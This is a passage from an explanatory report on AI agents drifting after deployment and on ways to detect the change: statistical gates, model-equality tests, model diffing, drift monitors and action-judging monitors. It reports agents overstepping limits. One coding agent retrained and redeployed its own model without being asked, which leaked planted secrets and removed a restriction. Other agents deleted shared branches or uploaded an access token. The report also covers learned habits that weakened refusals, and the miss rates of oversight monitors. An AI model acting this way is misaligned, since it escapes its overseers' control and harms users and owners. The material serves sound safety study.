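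| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of feedback, 40 written cases | Harmful shortcuts | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

No remedy restored the original level of safety. Additional safety training also failed to restore it after changes to a model's weights, raising one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

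The tool experiments are harder to interpret. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair encouraged the agent to write a tool, and the second was a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite other files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but that is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety beforehand raised this rate to 69.0%.

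These tests have no measurement from before the agent learned. A model that can't spot malicious code in a project probably couldn't do so when it was released. When the agent is allowed to add tools, this original weakness becomes a lasting fault in one copy of the system. The memory and workflow results are better evidence of acquired behaviour, because the same model behaved more safely without the notes or the new workflow.

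### An agent that replaced its own model

Researchers built the agents in these experiments to learn, but in September 2026 the AI lab Irregular described a coding agent that retrained a model without being asked. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent ran on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and maintained an application that translated ordinary questions into an invented query language. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to make sure the application handled their queries, and gave it full access to the computer's command line.

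The agent fine-tuned the language model behind the application and put the new version into service, although it could have changed the application's code instead. The agent ran on the same model, so it had also changed itself. Irregular had hidden six invented pieces of personal or secret information in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a home address, without access to the data. In a related test, retraining also removed a restriction that the testers had built into the model.

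This happened in a test environment, and TechRadar doesn't report how many attempts it took or how often the agent chose another solution. Still, a single case shows that owners can't assume a system without a learning feature is locked. An agent that can reach its own weights, run training software and restart the service can make itself adaptive. Removing the agent's write access to the deployed model would prevent this.

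### Frozen models and statistical gates

One proposed safeguard is to freeze the model and let the agent learn only through a separate, fast-changing memory. MetaClaw's skills-only version works this way, but Kimi-K2.5 gained only 6.9 percentage points from skills alone, compared with 19.2 when its weights were also updated. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting in the model, but it does not keep the agent safe. In the memory experiment, the coding model's refusals fell by nearly half even though its weights were frozen. Someone still has to read the agent's notes and recognise the harmful ones, which may look as harmless as a remark that customers like refunds.

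Another safeguard is a gate that admits a change only if it passes a test. Ordinary significance tests don't work well here. An agent that checks the result after every task, and stops as soon as it looks good, will eventually accept useless changes by luck. Sengupta's design uses anytime-valid tests, which remain correct however often the agent looks. A simple test of this kind works like a series of bets with a starting stake of 1:

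$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the new version's score on task $i$ minus the old version's, with scores between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the stake that the test bets each time. If the new version is no better on average, the stake is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% risk of error, the gate therefore requires a stake of 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a task that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a task that only the old version solves halves it, so eight wins in a row are enough to pass the gate.

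If each bad change had a 5% chance of being accepted, an agent that proposes hundreds of changes would still let some bad ones through, so Sengupta divides a fixed error budget among all the proposed changes. A change with a budget of 0.5% needs its stake to reach 200, which 14 straight wins would achieve. The system also records each decision and gives every revised scaffold a new identity, which would help an owner find out when a behaviour first appeared.

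Sengupta tried the system on 52 software problems with several frozen models. It raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may account for part of the gain. More importantly, Sengupta left out the gate for scaffold changes because it took too much time, so the results don't show whether the gate stops harmful changes. The runs also included no weight training. Sengupta leaves open whether the mathematical guarantees still hold when an agent produces the data and tests that the system uses to judge it.

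Even a perfect gate checks only what its score measures. AFlow's final workflow had lost refusals but was better at programming, so it would probably have passed a test of programming skill. A gate could catch this if it also required that refusals not fall, but someone would have to anticipate the problem. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of self-improving systems, finds that improvement is strongest where results are checked formally and weakest where the model evaluates itself. Many formal checks exist for programming, but few can determine whether a refund was reasonable.

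People can also serve as the gate. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, a model edited its own weights. The later sessions included an outside check before submission, and the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported. The researchers still recommend that a person approve every self-made model, according to The Rio Times. Such approval would be practical for an occasional new set of weights, but hardly for an agent that writes notes all day.

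### From short runs to months of use

Shao and colleagues observed 100 conversations, 200 training steps, or 20 rounds of workflow revision. Such short runs can easily miss rare events. If one conversation in 1,000 teaches an agent a harmful lesson, there is a 90% chance that a run of 100 conversations will include none of them. An agent that serves 200 customers a day would still have such a conversation about every five days. The refund in the simulation happened to occur early enough for the researchers to see it.

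Gradual changes are also hard to extrapolate. Safety fell steadily during Absolute-Zero's 200 steps, but it could level off later or keep falling. SEAL's forgetting might slow down or become severe after thousands of texts.

The misevolution experiments mostly changed one part of an agent at a time, but a product may change several at once. A bad note could lead an agent to write a faulty tool, and weight training could then reinforce the tool's use. Suppliers also replace the underlying model, in Cursor's case several times a day, so one version may read notes that another wrote. None of these experiments ran long enough, or changed enough parts, to measure these combined effects.

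Real use could also be safer than the laboratory. A manager would probably notice a sudden rise in refunds and correct the agent, and real customers give more varied feedback than a simulation does. The experiments show that these failures can happen and how some of them start, but an owner can't use them to predict the failure rate over a year of use.

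## Comparing a system with its earlier self: methods and their tests

An owner who can't predict how an agent will change over a year can still compare it afterwards with its reference version. Someone who can only send requests and read the replies can often tell that a system has changed, and sometimes what it can no longer do. Identifying which layer changed, or which data caused the change, requires access to old versions, weights or training data.

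### Questioning a robot after an update

Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a rover that needed a half-full battery to collect rock samples but, since an update, needs a full one. Mission planners who don't know about the change will struggle to collect enough samples.

The DAAISy method starts from a written model of what the rover could do before the update. For each action, the model lists preconditions, which are statements that must be true before the action, and effects, which are statements that the action makes true or false.

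| Collecting a sample | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Has analysis equipment; is at the site; battery half full | Sample taken; store full; battery no longer half full; battery at reserve level |
| After the update | Has analysis equipment; is at the site; battery full | Sample taken; store full; battery no longer full; battery half full |

The model has an entry for every fact that could appear among the preconditions or effects of each action. An entry's value is "true", "false" or "absent". The drift between two models is the number of entries with different values:

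$$\Delta(M_1, M_2) = \big|\{\gamma : \mu_{M_1}(\gamma) \neq \mu_{M_2}(\gamma)\}\big|$$

Here $\gamma$ is an entry and $\mu_M(\gamma)$ is its value in model $M$. The rover's drift is 5 because five entries differ: two preconditions (a half-full battery and a full one) and three effects, one for each battery level. An operator would probably describe all five as a single change, so the count is a poor guide to how much a change matters.

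A query consists of a starting situation and a list of actions. The rover tries the actions, usually in a simulator, and the reply is the number it completed and the situation at the end. Suppose the rover starts at the site with its equipment and a half-full battery, and the only action listed is to collect a sample. According to the old model, it should complete one action. The updated rover completes none and its situation stays the same, so something about this action has changed.

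Asking about every entry would take a long time, so DAAISy first checks a short log of the rover's recent behaviour against the old model and marks the entries that may have changed. For each marked entry, it considers all three possible values, chooses queries whose replies would differ depending on the value, and discards the values that the replies rule out. On the Rovers benchmark, where half of the 402 entries had changed, this took 61 queries on average. An earlier method that relearns the model from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy.

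Lost abilities are harder to notice than gained ones, because a log contains only what the rover did. If the rover became able to collect samples with a nearly empty battery, a single log entry would contradict the old model. But a rover that can no longer collect them with a half-full battery may recharge first, and its log will still show successful samples. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent always take the shortest route to its goal, and compare its number of steps with that of the shortest plan under the old model. If the agent now needs more steps, it has lost some ability, and DAAISy queries the agent about the first action where the two plans differ. This works for a planning program that can be set to find the shortest plan, but commercial agents rarely have such a setting.

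The savings reduce accuracy because DAAISy investigates only the entries that the log gives it reason to suspect, and in the tests the log was ten actions long. When every entry had changed, its models were at least 50% accurate, whereas relearning from scratch always produced a fully accurate model. The method is therefore best suited to small changes. The researchers created the changes by altering entries at random, and real updates may follow a different pattern.

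DAAISy assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, that the assessor can observe every relevant fact, and that a simulator is available. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops the first assumption. In its example, a café robot told to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, runs out of charge 20% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The method found the right model for several simulated systems, using at most 4% as many observations as one version of a rival method. It could help to detect a fall in the robot's success rate from 70% to 50%, but it would have to relearn the whole model for each check.

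Two later papers extend this work. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that relearns its model while the rules of its environment keep changing. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) uses similar models to describe the planning abilities of systems such as foundation models. For a coding assistant, however, someone would still have to write down the relevant facts, and there would be far more of them than for a system described by facts such as its battery level.

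### Comparing samples of text

Customers of a language model can compare its answers over time without such a list of facts. Because even an unchanged model's answers vary, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts rather than a single pair of answers. One sample comes from the service the customer wants to check. The other comes either from published weights, to find out whether a supplier is serving the model it names, or from the same service at an earlier date.

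The test measures the similarity of two answers, $k(y, y')$, by the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates a distance between the reference $P$ and the service $Q$:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\; y' \sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

Suppose that two answers from the same source agree at 30% of positions on average, for either source, while two answers from different sources agree at only 20%. The distance is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero, apart from chance. To allow for chance, one can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart as the original ones.

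With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much less likely to detect a change when the only difference was that the weights were stored as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. An owner can therefore sometimes detect a change without guessing what it affects.

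In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. All of Together's passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together, but the paper states that nobody shared the results with the company before publication. A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. The test also doesn't show whether the cause was compression, fine-tuning or a fault in the supplier's software.

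Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from the official models' on two benchmarks. The paper cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the service is genuine.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

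At GPT-4.1's prices, running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that reduces this to 14 cents. It sends the letter "x", asks for one word piece in reply, and reads the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over several requests.

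They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models, some fine-tuned for only a single step. Their method gave a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model equality testing. They then checked 189 live services every hour for over four months and found 2.2 likely changes per service a year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The method doesn't distinguish between causes, so some of these may have been hardware changes that no user would notice. It also requires the supplier to report probabilities, which only 23% of reachable services did on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models.

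For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use what they call border inputs, prompts for which the model's two best candidates for the next word are almost tied. If their scores differ by $\delta$, and these are the only serious candidates, the model picks the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting for how random the choice is. In an exact tie $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change in the weights raises $\delta$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ becomes 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At 0.001 it becomes more than 99.99%, and a prompt that used to produce two different answers now practically always produces the same one.

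Such prompts are easy to find on most services. The researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer, which usually takes fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 services and report that it detects changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method.

All these tests are most useful when a change affects every request, but a supplier could send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor runs the published weights to generate many answers to each prompt and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same weights, every rank is equally likely. The paper reports that this test detects partial substitution better than earlier ones.

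However, *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, found that with 200 requests, neither this test nor model equality testing had any power to detect 10% substitution once the auditor allowed for honest differences between suppliers. Honest suppliers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, all of which change the text, so an auditor needs a more lenient threshold to avoid accusing them.

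API-TAIL relies on the fact that such settings shift all the answers somewhat, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are very unlikely for the real one. It scores each answer by how surprising its words are to the real model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is how surprising word piece $t$ is, $H_t$ is how surprising a piece chosen by the model itself would be on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request.

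In the other three cases, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, and in one the test almost never detected the substitution. Partial switches between neighbouring releases are therefore especially hard to detect. TokenRhythm itself ran the comparison with competing methods, using adapted versions of their tests. API-TAIL also needs the real model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it.

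*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that a dishonest reseller could also evade a test by recognising some of the audit prompts and passing only those to the real model. The paper therefore combines evidence from many prompts, so that a strong difference on a few still counts.

An operator who suspects that an agent has learned a bad habit can use these tests to check first whether the supplier has changed the model. The test prompts have to go straight to the model, without the agent's notes and instructions, because otherwise a change in the notes can be mistaken for a change in the model. If the model has changed, the habit may have come with the update. If the test finds no change, the agent's memory and tools become more likely causes, though the test may have missed a small change.

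### Swapping one layer at a time

Someone who can run old versions can test the layers directly, by giving the same tasks to the agent with reference or current weights, and with its memory on or off. Take an invented example. An agent that processes invoices has had new weights since its release and has built up a year of notes. Its success rates on the same set of tasks are:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
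|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | 10% | 15% |
| Current weights | 40% | 85% |

The agent has improved by 75 percentage points. Memory alone adds 5 points to the reference version and the new weights alone add 30, which leaves 40 points that belong to neither change alone:

$$85 - 40 - 15 + 10 = 40$$

Statisticians call this an interaction. Perhaps the old model ignored its notes and the new one follows them. Anyone who tests only one order of changes will miss the interaction. Memory seems to add 5 points if the engineers switch it on before replacing the weights, and 45 if they switch it on afterwards. Both figures are correct, but a manager who sees only the first might delete the notes as nearly worthless, which would reduce the current agent's success rate from 85% to 40%.

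The same calculation applies to harmful behaviour. If the percentages were the share of invoices that the agent approved without a required check, either deleting the notes or restoring the old weights would prevent more than half of these approvals. If even the reference version without memory approved 85% of invoices this way, the behaviour would be original.

Small tests can easily give misleading results. With 100 independent tasks per cell, the 95% range for the interaction is roughly 25 to 55 points, so there is clearly an interaction, but the 5-point difference for memory alone could be due to chance. With 20 tasks per cell, the range for the interaction widens to about 6 to 74 points.

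Agents also differ between identical runs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) deals with this in experiments on agents that play games and save what they learn. It compares an agent's moves in the same position with and without a saved item. If the agent chooses moves partly at random, the item counts as having an effect only if it changes more moves than differ between two runs without it. A second rule separates better decisions from fewer formal errors:

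$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{legal}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{legal})$$

A note that merely stops an agent from making illegal moves raises the first factor. The paper counts a change as an improvement at the task only if the second factor rises.

The tests have to run on copies, with the memory restored after each task, or the agent will learn from the early tasks and do better on the later ones. The tasks should also be new, because the notes may contain the answers to old ones. Shao and colleagues swapped one layer in their experiment on coding strategies, comparing the same model with and without its notes. Swapping all six layers of a product like Claude Code would produce 64 combinations, so an engineer would begin with the layers that changed around the time the behaviour appeared.

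Swapping layers between the earlier and current systems shows which layer a behaviour depends on, but not always whether the behaviour is new. A helpful note may only have brought out an ability the model already had. Some swaps also create combinations that were never used in practice. For example, old weights may do badly with new notes simply because a different model wrote them.

### Looking inside both versions

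With both sets of weights, researchers can also compare what happens inside the models, which they call model diffing. The simplest method runs the old and new versions on the same texts and averages the difference in their activations:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_{\text{new}}(x_i) - a_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big]$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that after narrow fine-tuning, this difference reveals much about the training data, even when the texts $x_i$ are unrelated to that data. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model produce text resembling the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed this information from the difference, so the method may work less well on commercial models, which developers train on broad mixtures.

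An average can't separate several changes that happened together. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) proposed a tool for this, the crosscoder. It is a small network that receives the activations of both models for the same text and has to rebuild both from one shared list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. A feature might stand for legal language or a refusal. Each feature $j$ has one direction in the old model's activations, $d_j^{\text{old}}$, and one in the new model's, $d_j^{\text{new}}$. Their lengths indicate which model uses it:

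$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

If $r_j$ is near 0.5, both models use the feature, and if it is near 1, only the new one seems to, so $r_j$ could be used to find acquired features directly. However, in another 2025 paper, Minder and colleagues showed that the usual way of training crosscoders makes some features look new even though the old model has them too. Limiting the number of active features in a different way reduced the problem.

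A crosscoder can also miss real changes, because two versions of a model are mostly the same and missing a small difference adds little to its error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the list for features that the two versions don't share. The researchers tried it on ten test models with known, narrow changes, such as emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. It found a relevant feature in all ten, compared with six for the best competing method. A feature counted only if strengthening it changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, which is a good safeguard against over-interpretation. But the researchers knew what change they were looking for, and an auditor with a thousand candidate features and no known fault would have a harder job.

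The two models don't have to be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. This could help an owner whose supplier has replaced one company's model with another's, if both companies have published their models' weights. The comparison could still miss a behaviour that such texts rarely trigger.

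### Tracing a behaviour to its data

A developer who has found a new behaviour will want to know which training examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how the model would have differed if one example had counted slightly more. For a training example $z$ and a behaviour $q$, the estimated change in the model's penalty on $q$ is

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means that the example makes the behaviour more likely. Apart from $H$, the formula has the same form as the estimate of how training on a new task affects an old one. $H$ describes how the training penalty curves as the weights change, and for a large model it has too many entries to calculate. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

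The results are estimates of how the system would change if a single example counted slightly more or less in training. If hundreds of similar examples taught the behaviour together, removing the top-ranked one may make no difference. The most convincing check is to train again without the suspected examples. Repeating a large model's original training is too expensive, but a company that fine-tuned a support agent on old tickets could repeat the fine-tuning.

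OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of word pieces within seconds. The search is possible because the institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. Finding no match proves little, because a model can learn a fact from differently worded text or pick up a trait through subliminal learning.

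Tracing is much easier when the behaviour comes from an agent's notes. An engineer can delete half the notes from a copy of the agent, test whether the behaviour remains, and then repeat the process on the half that produces the behaviour. If a single note is responsible, nine rounds are enough to find it among 500. If the behaviour depends on two notes together, it may disappear whichever half the engineer deletes.

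### Records to keep from the start

Most of these comparisons are impossible if nobody saved the right things before the change.

| Method | Access it requires | What to save at release |
|---|---|---|
| Differential assessment | A simulator and control of the starting situation | The model of preconditions and effects |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary requests | Prompts, settings and several answers to each prompt |
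| Log-probability tracking | Requests that return probabilities | Repeated readings for one fixed prompt |
| Layer swapping | The ability to run old versions | Weights or a fixed model version, scaffold, memory, tools and permissions |
| Model diffing | Both sets of weights | The old weights |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | The data for each round of training |

A customer of a closed model can't save its weights and may lose the old version when the supplier retires it. Saved answers are then the only evidence of how that version behaved. Engineers should take dated snapshots of an agent's memory at release and regularly afterwards, because the agent may overwrite the note that started a habit. They can then find the last snapshot from before the habit appeared and read only what the agent added after it.

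An update log helps to narrow down when a system's behaviour changed, but *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a deployed agent's performance also changed outside its recorded releases. An owner who tested only after each release would have missed these changes, so regular tests are needed too.

Changes in who reviewed that agent's work also complicated its evaluation, hiding a real improvement until the researchers adjusted for them. An owner who relies on human ratings should therefore record who gave each rating, and save some of the agent's early work so that later reviewers can rate it alongside new work.

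## Detecting that a system has gone wrong: methods and their trials

An owner can compare saved versions of a system to find out afterwards whether it has changed. To notice trouble while the system is running, they need a monitor, a separate process that follows the system's inputs, internal states, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm. Someone must first decide what counts as going wrong, usually by reference to a written specification, the system's past behaviour, or the intent of the person who runs it.

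If a company forbids its customer-service agent from granting refunds over $200, a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the rule. If the company knows only that the agent normally gets about 2% of refunds wrong, a statistical test can detect a rise in that rate. But if refunds should go only to customers with a genuine complaint, a person or another language model has to read each conversation and judge whether the complaint is genuine.

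These standards often give different results. If an agent has granted unreasonable refunds since its release, comparing it with its past won't reveal the problem. Fifty refunds of $190 to the same customer each satisfy the rule, even if the total is unreasonable. An agent that stops paying fraudulent claims has improved, but it will look abnormal for a while.

### Change over time

The standard test for a change in a failure rate is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection:

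$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k\big)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the number of failures in batch $t$, $m$ is the normal number, and $k$ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The test raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Suppose an engineer checks refunds in batches of 100, with $m = 2$, $k = 1$ and $h = 5$. A normal batch adds 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the sum stays at zero. If failures rise to 5 per batch, each batch adds 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and the third batch brings the sum to 6 and sets off the alarm. A single batch with 5 failures adds only 2, which the next two normal batches cancel.

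If failures occur at random with an average of 2 per batch, this test gives a false alarm about once in 400 batches. Lowering $h$ to 3 would catch the rise one batch earlier but cause more false alarms.

Small or slow changes are harder to detect. If failures rise from 2 to 3 per batch and stay there, each batch adds 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the sum doesn't change, although the agent now fails 50% more often. Real counts vary, so a run of bad batches would probably set off the alarm eventually, but that alarm would look much like a false one.

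A baseline that keeps adapting is worse at detecting a slow rise. Suppose failures per batch increase by one every ten batches. With $m$ fixed at 2, the alarm comes on the sixteenth batch after the rise begins. Suppose the engineer instead sets $m$ to the average of the previous ten batches, perhaps because complaints vary with the season. At each increase, $x$ exceeds $m$ by exactly 1, which $k$ cancels, and then the average catches up. Failures could climb from 2 to 20 per batch over 180 batches while the sum stays at zero. An engineer who needs an adapting baseline should therefore run a second test against a fixed baseline from the reference version.

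The test also can't distinguish behaviour drift from a shift in the environment unless the engineer runs it on a fixed set of tasks, and then it no longer covers what customers actually ask.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Counting failures can reveal a problem too late. A wrong refund may take weeks to discover, and a driverless car needs a warning before it crashes. Another type of detector therefore ignores results and measures how much each input differs from the training data. Researchers call unfamiliar kinds of input out-of-distribution.

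In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella ran an autoencoder alongside a learned driving program in a simulator. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene. The detector raised false alarms on 5.12% of images in sunny weather, the condition it was trained on, and on 13.48% in light rain. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 5.12% rate produces a false alarm about every two seconds.

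They then retrained the detector on its false alarms. To find these without human labels, they looked for images that set off the alarm although the driving program was confident. They measured confidence by running the program several times with different parts of its network randomly switched off and comparing the steering angles. This method found 98% of the false alarms in sunshine and 94% in rain. Retraining on these images reduced the detector's false-alarm rate to 0.09% in sunshine and 1.05% in rain. Using the car's distance from the centre of its lane instead of the program's confidence found fewer than half of the false alarms. However, the confidence check took so much computing that the car drove noticeably worse above 15 miles per hour.

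The lower false-alarm rate is convincing, but the evidence that the detector still catches real trouble is weak. The car failed only twice, and the detector caught both failures before and after retraining. Two out of two is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%. Stocco and Tonella also warn that retraining can make the detector less sensitive. If the car gets through thick fog safely a few times, images of fog may enter the detector's training data, and the next fog will raise no alarm. This is the same problem as the adapting baseline, but it is harder to notice because nobody sees $m$ change.

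Conformal detectors set their thresholds in a more principled way, so that the developer knows the false-alarm rate in advance. The developer keeps some normal inputs out of training and uses the detector to score how strange each one is. A new input's p-value is the share of these inputs that score at least as high as it does. If 20 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.02. As long as inputs are independent and come from the same source as before, flagging those with p-values below 0.02 gives false alarms about 2% of the time.

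A single small p-value may be chance, but several in a row are suspicious. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines them into one number:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_i \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an input with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The integral averages over all values of $\varepsilon$, so there is no need to choose one. A cumulative-sum test then uses $M_t$ in place of the failure count.

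One trial used airport photographs from Boeing. The detector learned from 23,403 pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles, and the test set also included pictures of people, which were not in its training data. It scored about 0.85, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen picture from the unknown class as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one about 85% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which pictures a person should check first, but not to be the only protection for someone on a runway. In video, successive frames are nearly identical, so their p-values aren't independent and the guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer holds exactly.

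A system can also be right about inputs unlike those it was trained on. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, worked on a monitor for US Navy software that would follow movements on carrier decks and keep learning at sea, though they tested it only on pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees scored 100% on digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22% on those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. An alarm on every unfamiliar digit would have been unnecessary for the smaller turns but essential for the larger ones.

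Their monitor therefore also used the classifiers' confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, which can't be measured directly on unlabelled live data. When the digits rotated slowly, confidence fell along with accuracy, and the monitor correctly reported that the versions without sufficient retraining no longer met their requirements. When the digits rotated quickly, retraining barely helped. The monitor could miss a system that is confidently wrong, and a system that retrains on its own confident answers could become one.

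### Enforced limits

When the specification is precise, a monitor can also take over control. In run-time assurance, a complex controller, such as a learned one, flies the aircraft until the aircraft nears a safety boundary. Then a simple controller that engineers have verified brings it back. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. The safety proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so the learned controller can change every day without invalidating the proof.

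Suppose a drone must never go below a height $z_{\min}$. If it is descending at speed $v$, the switch takes a time $\tau$ to act, and the backup can slow the descent at a rate $a$, then the backup has to take over at or above

$$z_{\text{switch}} = z_{\min} + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and $a = 10$ metres per second squared, the margin is 10 + 20 = 30 metres. With a floor of 100 metres, the backup takes over at 130 metres, whatever the learned controller commands.

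The guarantee holds only if the numbers in it are accurate. If ice on the wings halves $a$, the drone needs 50 metres and will sink to 80. A faulty altimeter has the same effect. Engineers can use larger margins, but then the backup interrupts more often, including during manoeuvres that would have been safe.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose controller included a neural network that learned in flight, with the aircraft's conventional controls as a fallback. Learning in flight lets the network adjust to damage that nobody planned for, but such damage also makes the assumptions about the aircraft that the fallback relies on wrong.

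An operator should record each time the backup takes over. If a learned controller used to trigger the backup once in 50 flights and now does so once in 10, it has become worse even though no flight broke a limit. The cumulative-sum test works on these counts as well as on failures.

Run-time assurance needs a boundary that someone can write down and a safe state to return to. For a coding assistant, that boundary could be a ban on deleting anything outside one folder, but whether the assistant should delete a particular file inside the folder depends on what the user wanted.

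### Monitors that judge an agent's actions

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its own agents did more than their users intended. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The commands were ordinary, so a list of forbidden commands would have either missed them or blocked much normal work.

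Claude Code's auto mode tries to judge intent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it sends each of the assistant's tool calls through a classifier, a model that decides whether to let the action proceed. Auto mode combines a quick first check with a closer one. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 artificial data leaks, with these results as gu-log (2026) gives them:

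| Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The closer check removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

An outside test of 253 actions by a Claude model in auto mode, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced a far worse figure. The monitor blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, missing 81%, and also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones. The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made the cases much harder than most real work. The two results are compatible, but either one alone would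 give an owner a very misleading idea of the product, so owners need miss rates for cases like their own.

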